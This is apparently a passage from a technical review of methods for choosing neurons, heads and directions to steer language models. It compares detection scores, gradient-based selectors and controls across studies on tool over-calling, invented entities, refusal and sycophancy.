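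The filter makes some sense for gated neurons, because a neuron whose activation changes sign between the two groups adds its output weights on one and subtracts them on the other. But the filter rejects a neuron that goes from 5 to 1 and passes one that goes from 0.1 to −0.1, even though the first changes the stream far more. Neurons A and B would both fail, since their averages are positive on both groups.

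Dong and colleagues steer the model by adding a fraction of the mean difference to each chosen neuron at every step. They intervene only when a small classifier predicts from the prompt that the model will fail. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy rose by about 13 points on both the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

Those gains are three problems each, on test sets of only 23 and 22 problems. Without the sign filter, the method solved one fewer problem on the first set and two fewer on the second. Steering random neurons solved three fewer problems than no steering on each set. These results support the method, but none is conclusive. The gains are smaller on larger test sets, such as a rise from 88.3 to 89.1 percent on 1,319 school maths problems.

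The main results also come from greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. Under greedy decoding, steering a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 added about 9 and 14 points on the two AIME sets. With Qwen3's official sampling settings and four runs, it added about one point on each, within the variation between runs. Most of the main improvement therefore depends on greedy decoding, though the neurons may still matter for reasoning, and those chosen on AIME did help slightly on coding tasks.

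### Decision trees for sentiment

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar et al., 2026) used English words and short phrases that people had rated as very pleasant or very unpleasant, along with translations into 10 other languages. No pairs were available because many languages lack collections of labeled sentences.

Laurent and colleagues used the coordinates of the hidden state after each layer as their units. For each layer, they trained 100 small decision trees to tell pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Each branch of a tree tests whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold, and they kept every coordinate that improved the prediction anywhere in the trees. Unlike the scores used so far, this method considers units together. A coordinate can qualify even if it helps only in combination with another, and one that duplicates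 a chosen coordinate may never be used. They then added the mean difference between pleasant and unpleasant words, restricted to the chosen coordinates.

The models continued neutral sentences, and a continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language. Gemma 3 4B succeeded 94 percent of the time in English, 59 percent in Hausa and 27 percent in Sundanese. Qwen3 4B succeeded 2 percent of the time in Hausa. So coordinates chosen on isolated words and phrases can steer whole passages, but only in languages the model writes well enough.

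For Hausa in Gemma, steering the chosen coordinates succeeded in 56 of 100 trials, while steering equally many random ones in the same layers succeeded in 16. Few other controls match both the layer and the number of units, but this one doesn't match the size of the push, and the random set may even push harder. In Gemma, the full mean-difference vector has a length of over 10,000 in some layers, while the part in the chosen coordinates peaks at around 500. Most of the length therefore lies in coordinates that the trees never used, and a random set can easily include some of them. That would explain why random steering often produced gibberish or the wrong language.

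It also supports the objection to raw differences more strongly than AUSteer's own results do. Ranking by mean difference would have put those large coordinates first, and in early trials with Qwen and Llama, steering all coordinates at once often made the text incoherent.

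## Tool calls and invented entities: accurate detectors that fail to steer

Two studies from 2026 built very accurate detectors of a model's mistakes and then tried to correct the mistakes by steering. The first is about models that call a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, when they shouldn't. The second is about models that answer questions about places and people that don't exist.

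### Unneeded tool calls

A language model calls a tool by writing a specially formatted request, which other software carries out. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. They focused mainly on over-calling, which means making a call when the prompt offers no tool or only an irrelevant one. They sampled eight replies to each prompt and kept the prompts on which a model made the mistake in all eight replies or in none.

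A classifier using feed-forward neuron activations at the last token of the prompt predicted over-calling with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.996. Ke and colleagues then steered with the neurons that had the largest weights in a classifier of this kind, but the effect was not distinguishable from that of controls (p = 0.238). A difference at least that large would arise about one time in four even if the choice of neurons didn't matter.

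Classifier weights can mislead, and not only in language models. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of brain recordings, points out that classifiers give weight to sources with no relevant signal because these help to cancel noise. Suppose neuron A's activation is the signal plus some noise, and neuron B's is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts B from A, so it gives B as much weight as A, although B carries no information about the concept. AP and AUROC score each neuron separately and would rank B at chance level, so this is more a problem for classifier weights than for those scores. The problem isn't universal either. In XLM-R, a multilingual model, Antverg and Belinkov found that ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe worked about as well for interventions as ranking them by mean difference.

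### Selecting neurons by contribution

Ke and colleagues next selected neurons by how much they write to the residual stream, measured as the length of the vector that a neuron adds:

|h| · ‖w_out‖

where h is the neuron's activation and ‖w_out‖ is the length of its output weights. The neuron's contribution is the average of this value over a group of prompts. An activation of −0.5 with output weights of length 4 gives 2, while an activation of 3 with output weights of length 0.2 gives only 0.6. Ke and colleagues took the top 3 percent of neurons on prompts where the model fails and the top 3 percent on prompts where it behaves correctly, then merged the two lists. For over-calling in Qwen3 4B, this gave 13,440 neurons.

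This selector's choices barely depend on the concept. Its neuron rankings on failed and correct prompts have a correlation of 0.946, so it mostly finds neurons that contribute a lot in both cases. A neuron that contributes 2.0 on failed prompts and 1.9 on correct ones is likely to be selected, while one that contributes 0.3 and 0 is not, even if it detects the failure perfectly.

The concept enters through the steering vector. For each layer, Ke and colleagues compute

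d = Σ (average h_j on correct prompts − average h_j on failed prompts) · w_out,j

over the selected neurons j. They scale d to a fixed fraction of the typical length of the layer's feed-forward output and add it at the last token of the prompt and the first five tokens of the reply. So each neuron's share of the push depends on its mean difference, which is a detection score, as well as on its output weights. A neuron can't add much to d unless it has a large contribution in at least one of the two groups. The selection may therefore work mainly by keeping most of the difference between the groups, and steering with all the neurons in each layer would test this.

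The matched random control used the same number of randomly drawn neurons from each layer, with d computed in the same way and scaled to the same length. Matching the length rules out a longer d as the only reason the chosen neurons steered better, a possibility that most of the random controls described so far left open. The table gives the percentage of prompts with no tool on which the model still made a call, and the percentage of prompts requiring a tool on which it called the right one.

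| Model | Wrong calls: unsteered | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Right calls: unsteered | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11.4 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.4 | 11.4 | 58.0 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.1 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 95.6 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.0 | 2.3 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 58.1 | 69.8 |

Ke and colleagues report that steering removed 79 to 100 percent of over-calling in the Qwen models. For prompts with no tool, it removed 79 to 95 percent. The 100 percent figure matches the results for the 4B and 14B models, where calls to an irrelevant tool fell from about 1 percent to zero. Such calls fell by 57 percent in the 1.7B model and didn't change in the 8B model.

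Steering with random neurons sometimes reduces wrong calls too. In the 14B model, it removed over 40 percent of them. In the 4B model, five new random draws at twice the strength used in the table gave an average overall over-calling rate of 16.7 percent (standard deviation 12 points), compared with 27.1 percent without steering and 0.6 percent with the selected neurons. The selected neurons are clearly better, but a random set may do well by luck because its neurons also carry part of the difference between failed and correct prompts.

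Right calls fell as well because the vector controls the general tendency to call tools. To avoid this, Ke and colleagues steered only when a detector predicted a failure, and used a second detector and vector to prompt calls that the model would have omitted. Across the six models, over-calling fell from 13.1 to 2.6 percent on average, while right calls rose from 68.9 to 83.1 percent. An accurate detector was therefore useful for deciding when to steer, whether or not its own neurons could be used for steering. Ke and colleagues also tried to correct calls with wrong arguments, such as a wrong date. Their detectors identified these with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, but steering had no effect on them in either direction.

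A model's activations may also encode that it needs a tool without this affecting whether it calls one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe to predict whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it will call one. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, the two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal. They had to differ somewhat, because need and action disagreed on 26.5 to 54 percent of arithmetic prompts. Stronger evidence is that the first probe was right in most cases where the model called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one it needed. Forcing or blocking calls according to that probe reduced mismatches between need and action in Qwen3 8B from 41.6 to 9.4 percent on arithmetic.

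### Invented entities

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70 percent of questions about invented entities. They studied directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons, so the results bear on neuron selection only indirectly.

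Two directions built for detection both separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly. The first was the mean difference in activations between them. Adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. The second came from the vectors that score output tokens. It was the average vector for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". Adding it cut made-up answers from about 70 percent to about 40 percent and caused no refusals on 50 real questions. The second direction may have worked better because it was built from words that often begin a refusal.

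A third direction, which Galeone and colleagues call the intervention direction, promotes words such as "No" and "cannot" over words such as "Yes" and "The". Its cosine similarity with the direction built from cautious openings was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They treat this small but consistent similarity as a characteristic sign of the gap between detection and control.

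The word lists may better explain the cosine between the two directions. Both directions promote "I" and subtract "The", while one promotes "It" and the other subtracts it. If all token vectors were equally long and unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model, which could also explain why the cosine is consistent across models.

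They acknowledge that the cosine can't predict whether steering will work. For the choice between plain JSON and JSON inside a code block, one direction both detected the format and changed it in every answer. A second direction for the same choice, built from activations, was nearly orthogonal to it. The intervention direction for invented entities was only a moderate detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7, so ranking directions by detection would have missed it.

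Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction built from cautious openings by 15 degrees towards the intervention direction, giving 0.97 times the detection direction plus 0.26 times the part of the intervention direction orthogonal to it. Refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent on 30 questions about plausible invented entities, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", and from 40 to 73 percent on 30 questions about more obvious inventions. The model refused only one of 55 questions about real entities.

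These figures compare the rotated direction with no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 60 percent of the questions without steering and 85 percent with the unrotated direction. With the rotated direction it refused 90 percent, which is one more question than with the unrotated one.

Galeone and colleagues suggest that detection doesn't lead to refusal because the model tends to copy the entity's name. When they applied the logit lens to the residual stream at layer 25, the model predicted "Nor" with about 99 percent probability after the question about Norlandia. They say copying dominates the part of the stream outside the detection direction, which was typically 12 times as large as the part along it. Removing the part along the detection direction left the prediction almost unchanged.

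Copying may well outweigh the detection signal, but the evidence is incomplete. The imbalance is even larger for real entities, so it isn't specific to the failure. Any one direction is also likely to be a small part of a vector with 2,304 dimensions. A reply that starts with "Nor" could continue "Norlandia is a fictional country", so the model can copy the name without inventing an answer.

The layer may matter more. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used the same model and chose an SAE feature only because it was active on unknown entities and rarely on known ones. Adding its decoder vector raised refusals to almost 100 percent on questions about unknown entities. Galeone and colleagues also amplified an SAE feature for unrecognised names, up to 50-fold, but refusals did not increase.

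The best features in the earlier study were in the middle layers, while the one that failed was in layer 22 of 26. Ferrando and colleagues found that features for unknown entities weaken the attention heads that retrieve facts about the entity. That retrieval may already be complete by layer 22. The successful steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as a typical residual stream vector.

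In their one direct intervention on a group of neurons, Galeone and colleagues zeroed the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished invented from real entities, and the model's behavior didn't change. As with the expert units in GPT-2, this doesn't show what raising the neurons' activations would do.

### Why accurate detection is weak evidence

Ke and colleagues found that their selected neurons were hardly better at detection than random neurons from the same layers. With the full sets of thousands of neurons, the selected neurons' AUROC was at most 0.011 higher. For over-calling in Qwen3 4B, even random sets of 45 neurons averaged 0.989, compared with 0.996 for 45 neurons selected by contribution. Yet the full sets differed greatly in how well they steered.

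Adding up the activations of a few dozen weak detectors can produce an accurate one. Suppose a neuron's average activations on two groups of prompts differ by half a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.64 if its activations follow a bell curve. If 45 such neurons vary independently, their sum separates the groups by √45 times as much, or 3.35 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.99. Real neurons aren't independent, but a model has hundreds of thousands to choose from. An easily detected concept can therefore be detected from very many different sets of neurons, and there is no reason to expect most of these sets to steer the model.

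Selection matters more when the concept is harder to detect and the set is small. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than one neuron in a thousand to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was false. In Gemma 3 27B, predictions from the selected neurons were correct 83.6 percent of the time on trivia questions, compared with 65.2 percent for the same number of random neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) compared selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers on a similar task. The advantage of selection shrank as the sets grew from 4 to 256 neurons, and on one dataset selection gave no advantage in Qwen at any size.

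Even when the selected neurons detect better than random ones, other neurons may be able to replace them. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated Gao and colleagues' selection with some changes on Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, a sparse classifier needs only one, and chance variation in the data can determine which. The choice hardly affects detection, but it can greatly affect steering because the two neurons may have entirely different output weights.

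Steering with these neurons had a small effect. Zeroing nine of them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent.

A high detection score is stronger evidence that a neuron steers when fewer non-steering neurons also score high. Suppose 1 neuron in 100 would steer the model towards a concept, and 90 percent of those are accurate detectors. If only 3 percent of the other neurons are accurate detectors, a neuron picked for its accuracy has a 23 percent chance of steering. If the concept is so easy to detect that 60 percent of the other neurons detect it accurately, the chance falls to 1.5 percent, barely better than the 1 percent chance from picking at random.

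## Choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the output

When many neurons accurately detect a concept, a researcher needs another way to find the ones that can steer the model. The main alternative to ranking neurons by their activations is to estimate how much each one would change the output.

### Gradient times difference

Testing every neuron directly takes one extra run of the model per neuron, or about 37,000 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small. Gradients can estimate each neuron's effect without those runs. They give the derivative ∂o/∂h, which AUSteer's count leaves out, where o is the logit of a word the researcher wants the model to write and h is a neuron's activation. Multiplying this derivative by a small change in h approximates the resulting change in o, including effects through all later layers.

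One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, computes this gradient for every neuron at once. Most methods use the neuron's mean activation difference as the shift, so their estimate is the gradient multiplied by that difference.

| | Average with concept | Average without | Difference | Gradient | Estimated effect on o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
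| Neuron Q | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The mean difference ranks P far above Q, but shifting Q by its small difference has three times the effect.

The product still depends on detection, because a neuron that the concept doesn't activate has a difference of zero and so scores zero, however strongly it promotes the word.

For a feed-forward neuron whose output goes into the residual stream unchanged, the gradient is the dot product w_out · g, where w_out is the neuron's output weight vector and g is the gradient of o with respect to the stream after that layer. The vector g captures how the later layers process the neuron's contribution. The logit lens in effect replaces g with the word's output vector, as if there were no later layers.

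Using a direct projection of a neuron's output weights instead of its gradient can miss an important neuron. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3 4B for a number between 1 and 40 and looked for neurons that affect how often it answers 17. They ranked the neurons twice, multiplying each neuron's activation difference first by its gradient and then by the projection. They then tested the best candidates by changing them one at a time. The neuron they chose, in layer 29, ranked first by gradient and 31st by projection. Zeroing it raised the share of 17s from 2 to 77 percent on 16 new wordings of the request.

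The projection ranking also targeted only the first digit, while the gradient ranking targeted the whole number. Zeroing 100 random neurons with equally long output weights hardly changed the probability of 17, but some of those neurons may already have been almost inactive.

### Distributed Sparse Interventions

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) start from gradient times difference and then correct it. Their method, DSI, selects coordinates of the attention heads' outputs at the last token rather than feed-forward neurons. Qwen3 8B has 147,456 such coordinates. The method makes a model do a task that the prompt doesn't specify, such as naming a country's capital when the prompt contains only "Ecuador".

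1. Run the model on 100 prompts that include ten worked examples of the task and on 100 that include none. Compute each neuron's mean difference between the two groups.
2. On the prompts without examples, compute the gradient of the right answer's first token. Multiply it by the mean difference and keep the n neurons with the highest products.
3. Shift those neurons, compute the gradients again, and adjust the strength of each shift. Neurons can enter or leave the set as long as it has no more than n. Repeat for up to 50 steps, and run the whole search ten times from different starting points.
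4. Add the final shifts while the model answers new prompts without examples.

The third step is needed because the estimate describes the effect of slightly changing one neuron's activation while the others stay fixed. Attention multiplies activations together, so the effect of changing one can depend on the value of another. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both equal to 1, and the intervention raises each by 2. Each gradient is 1, so the estimated effects add up to 4, but the product increases by 8, from 1 to 9. Recomputing the second gradient after raising the first activation to 3 gives 3, so the estimated effects become 2 and 6, which add up to the correct total of 8.

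Ernst and colleagues looked for such errors in Llama 3.2 3B on translation from English to French. They sampled from the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects and shifted them one at a time. Some lowered the logit of the right answer, although all had positive estimates. When they shifted two neurons from different layers, the best strength for one depended on the other. These results cover only one task in one model.

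The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell covers six tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, and the second covers six that require picking a word from the prompt, such as the only fruit among animals.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 / 28 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 12 |
| Function vector, best layer | 57 / 63 | 33 / 43 | – |
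| 64 neurons, plain gradient | 65 / 56 | 59 / 51 | 74 / 78 |
| 64 neurons, modified gradient | 66 / 73 | 53 / 65 | 72 / 74 |
| 64 neurons, full DSI | 89 / 98 | 87 / 98 | 86 / 96 |

A function vector is a sum of average outputs from the attention heads that matter most across many tasks, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream at one layer. Although it has thousands of coordinates, steering with 64 well-chosen neurons works much better. In Qwen3, 4 to 32 neurons were enough for a range of tasks, and DSI often matched a prompt with ten examples. Spreading the neurons over several layers helped when the set was small, but a single layer could be enough for 64 or more.

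The modified gradient treats normalisation and activation functions as fixed scalings, which makes the estimate less sensitive to small changes in the input. Ernst and colleagues report that this modification and the repeated refinement both contribute consistently. In the table, however, the modification raises accuracy in three of the six settings and lowers it in the other three, while refinement adds between 14 and 34 points in all six.

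Refinement changes both which neurons are in the set and how strongly each one is adjusted, while the simpler versions use one strength for all neurons. The final sets differ substantially from the initial ones, but keeping the initial 64 neurons and tuning only their strengths would show how much the choice of neurons matters. The experiment includes neither this comparison nor a set chosen by mean difference alone, so it shows that a small set of neurons can switch on a task, but not how much the gradient helped to find that set.

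DSI also works for open-ended writing. On AxBench, where a model must work a given concept into its answers, DSI performed about as well as recent methods that change the whole residual stream. This took around 1,000 neurons in Gemma-2, though 64 were enough to match some earlier methods.

### Selectors compared

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven selectors under the same intervention. The selectors rank rows of weight matrices in both the attention and the feed-forward parts of a model. Zeroing a row sets one output of that matrix to zero. For each selector, they ranked all the rows in a model, zeroed the 30 percent ranked least important, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity should rise little if the selector has found rows that the model doesn't need.

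These are the results for five of the selectors on Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is the correlation between a selector's ranking from 8 texts and its ranking from 128.

| Selector | Stability | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weights times input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
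| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |

LRP passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the units at each layer. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between zero and the actual activation. Both methods estimate an effect on the output, and both find dispensable rows far better than mean activation does. Even so, the model is badly damaged at a perplexity of 66, and its average accuracy on eight tasks falls from 67 to 39 percent.

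When mean activations on two sets of texts rank neurons in nearly the same order, this shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that the ranking is sound.

This part of the audit tests general language modelling, not concept steering. Mean activation here is a row's average absolute output on ordinary text, with no comparison between texts with and without a concept. A control suggests that much of the failure comes from which layers the rows are in. Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as LRP had. Perplexity was 459, better than with LRP's own rows. When they instead matched the layer counts of integrated gradients, it was 1,301. Taking rows from the right layers therefore removes most of the gap to mean activation, which fits Feng and colleagues' objection that activations grow with depth. That objection doesn't apply to AP or AUROC.

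Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested feed-forward neurons in two models that handle images as well as text. Their selector, HONES, estimates effects without gradients. It finds the attention heads that a task depends on. For each neuron, it then takes the dot product of the neuron's contribution, h · w_out, with the output vector of the right answer, and measures how much disrupting one of those heads lowers this product. A neuron scores high if it promotes the right answer using information from those heads.

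They switched off the 1 percent of neurons that each selector ranked highest and measured the relative drop in performance, in percent. They averaged this drop over four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in images, captioning images, and matching images to text.

| Selector | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4 | 21.9 |
| Mean activation | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | 7.7 | 7.5 |
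| Entropy of that share (the idea behind LAPE) | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The activation rankings mostly beat random selection, but the neurons they find are much less important than those HONES finds. Switching off the neurons with the lowest entropy improved Qwen's answers to questions about images. In the table, it also improved text reading in both models, but each of the three activation rankings has the same text-reading result in both models, to two decimal places, so one of those columns is probably a copying error. HONES also leads on the other three tasks.

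The advantage of estimating effects varies with the model. On questions about images, neurons chosen by a gradient-based selector caused a drop of 20.8 percent in LLaVA, compared with 6.8 percent for neurons chosen by mean activation. In Qwen, the drops were 24.5 and 22.1 percent. Projecting each neuron's contribution directly onto the answer did poorly in both models, with drops of 7.4 and 9.8 percent, which again suggests that skipping the later layers is risky.

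A drop in performance shows that a model needs the neurons, but it may need them for almost anything it does. For steering, Wang and colleagues learned a scaling factor for each selected neuron. This raised LLaVA's average score from 0.572 to 0.595, while scaling random neurons left it at 0.572. The gain was much smaller than the drops might suggest.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026) made the broadest comparison of detection and steering in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. They built whole directions, rather than selecting neurons, for 15 tasks in ten models. For gender, for example, they contrasted "she" and "he" in the same sentence. Averaging the differences in activations gave the best detectors, but averaging the differences in gradients gave better steering. Most of this gain remained when they used gradients with respect to activations and steered in the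 usual way, without editing any weights.

Some of the gain may come from where in the text the neurons are measured. Activations before the pronoun are the same whichever pronoun follows, so the activation method has to use activations from after the pronoun has appeared. The gradient method uses the state before the pronoun, which is also where steering has to act. When Drechsel and Herbold tested this with SAE features, selecting the features before the pronoun improved steering in most models, but the results were still far below those of the gradient methods.

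### A neuron for capitals

Researchers use circuit tracing to find the units a model uses to get from a particular input to its answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits of ordinary feed-forward neurons. They scored the neurons by gradient times difference, with nearly the same modified gradient as DSI. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference while every other feed-forward neuron was held at its average activation.

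They then gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. There was no comparison text, so they multiplied each neuron's gradient by its activation. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way.

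A neuron in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state ("Austin" to "Texas") on most of the 50 questions by scaling this neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value.

This neuron is also a detector. An automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". It responds at the point where the name of a capital comes next and helps to produce one. Its label has a minus sign, which apparently means it works through negative activations, so a ranking by maximum activation might have missed it. Other neurons in the same circuit, in layers 3 and 4, respond to the word "capital". A ranking based on a concept set of sentences about capitals could easily have put those first.

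Scaling has an effect only where the neuron is already active, so the experiment doesn't show that this neuron could make the model name capitals in an unrelated text.

### Long answers

A capital city has a first token whose logit a researcher can use as the target. Verse doesn't. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use whole answers instead. They ask a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to reply in prose and once in verse, and keep both answers. They then run the prose prompt with one attention head's output copied from the verse run. The head's score is

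log p(verse answer) − log p(prose answer)

with both probabilities computed in the altered run. A head that carries the instruction to write verse should raise this difference. A gradient version of the score needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the heads.

They also ranked heads by the accuracy of a linear probe on each head's output, a selector based on detection. The tests covered verse, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) in three models. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. These success rates are averages over the nine combinations of model and task, and over many steering strengths and numbers of heads.

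| How the heads were steered | Heads chosen by effect | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwriting with the average | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Learned change (ReFT) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Choosing heads by detection improves on random heads by about half as much as choosing them by effect. The gap is large when steering adds the mean difference and small when it overwrites the heads. For verse in Qwen, however, overwriting worked much better with the probe's heads (0.45) than with those chosen by effect (0.20). The gradient version of the effect measurement matched the full version, with an overall average of 0.40.

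The averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong, and selection matters less at the best settings. In Qwen, adding the mean difference to random heads reached at least 94 percent success on all three tasks at some setting. With only 5 percent of the heads, the best success rates for refusal were 90 percent for heads chosen by effect, 68 percent for random heads and 56 percent for heads chosen by the probe. Selection is therefore most useful to someone who wants to change as little of the model as possible.

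Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same 50 pairs of prompts to choose the heads and to test them. On new datasets, the success rate fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal, and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model.

### The cost of a target

Computing power is a fairly small obstacle to using gradients. Mean activation needs only forward passes, LRP adds one backward pass per text, and the integrated gradients in the audit need 16. Scoring took under 15 minutes of GPU time per model. DSI needs much more computation, with up to 500 optimisation steps for each task and set size.

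Choosing a target for the gradient is the harder problem. A concept set identifies which texts are about birds, but a gradient also needs a quantity to differentiate, such as the logit of "sparrow". Targeting a list of bird words would select neurons that promote those words, and might miss a neuron that leads the model to describe a nest. In the DSI tests, an answer counted as correct if its first token was right, and the search had optimised for that same token.

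Whole texts make a broader target, but they also have features unrelated to the concept. For AxBench, Ernst and colleagues optimised the probability of texts that GPT-4o mini had written about each concept. Across 150 successful interventions in Gemma-2-9B, each using 256 neurons, they found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80 percent of the interventions. At least a quarter of the neurons in a typical set were therefore not specific to its concept. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to express concepts in general. Another possibility is that they just make Gemma write more like GPT-4o mini.

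The second half of the audit by Eswar and colleagues shows how hard it can be to rule out overfitting to a target. They looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests. Their target was the average logit of openings such as "I must decline" minus that of openings such as "Sure". They compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or both raised refusals of hate and crime prompts to 82–95 percent, while the model still refused at most 8 percent of the harmless prompts.

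The choice of rows clearly mattered, since the model refused 81 percent of hate prompts with the rows LRP chose but 27 percent with random rows from the same layers. LRP and integrated gradients shared only 3 to 6 percent of their top rows, so very different sets can produce the same behavior. Zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation lowered refusals of hate prompts from 49 to 12 percent, but that ranking again involved no contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

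The classifier that counted refusals also responds to typical refusal phrases, so a model that had only learned to begin answers with "Unfortunately" could satisfy both the target and the test. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is unlikely because the edit also succeeded on 45 new categories of harmful request. However, a model that habitually opened that way would pass on new categories too. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent, so the edit had made the model much more likely to refuse in general. A judge that reads the whole answer could tell whether the model withheld what the user asked for.

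## Testing the claims across models and tasks

Many steering results depend on a layer, a strength and a selector that researchers chose for one or two models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the conclusions. They ran four experiments on 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families.

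The main experiment tested steering towards 24 concepts arranged in pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or freedom and justice. The steering direction for Paris was the average residual stream over a few sentences about Paris minus the average over ten neutral sentences. This direction was added while the model processed neutral prompts. The effect was measured as the rise in the log-probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" minus the rise for words about Tokyo.

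### Four requirements

Wu and colleagues set four requirements for a claim about steering:

1. Choose neurons, directions and settings on one set of data and score them on another.
2. Express the strength of an intervention as a share of the residual stream's length.
3. Show that the effect is specific and reversible. The Paris direction must favor Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither.
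4. Compare the result with null concepts, such as randomly labelled texts, and report a confidence interval.

Using the same data for selection and testing is a familiar error in neuroscience. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists it as circular analysis, or "double dipping". Some work on language neurons avoids it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), for example, selects neurons on one Wikipedia snapshot and tests them on separate text.

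For the strength, Wu and colleagues change the residual stream h to

h + c · ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

where d is the concept direction, ‖ ‖ means length, and c is the chosen share. If the stream has a length of 200 and c is 0.2, the push has a length of 40, however long d was to begin with. Without this step, the same coefficient can mean very different things. In the Qwen3 models, the raw direction's length varied between 12 and 27 percent of the stream's, with no clear relation to model size.

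Wu and colleagues acknowledge that directions of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, because it can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead scaled each direction until it changed the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

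Steering Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy with the mean difference between 128 pairs of texts had an effect of 4.23 on the model's preference between two answers. The mean difference was compared with 320 directions of each of three kinds.

| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that beat the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 |
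| Real pairs, with the two texts swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

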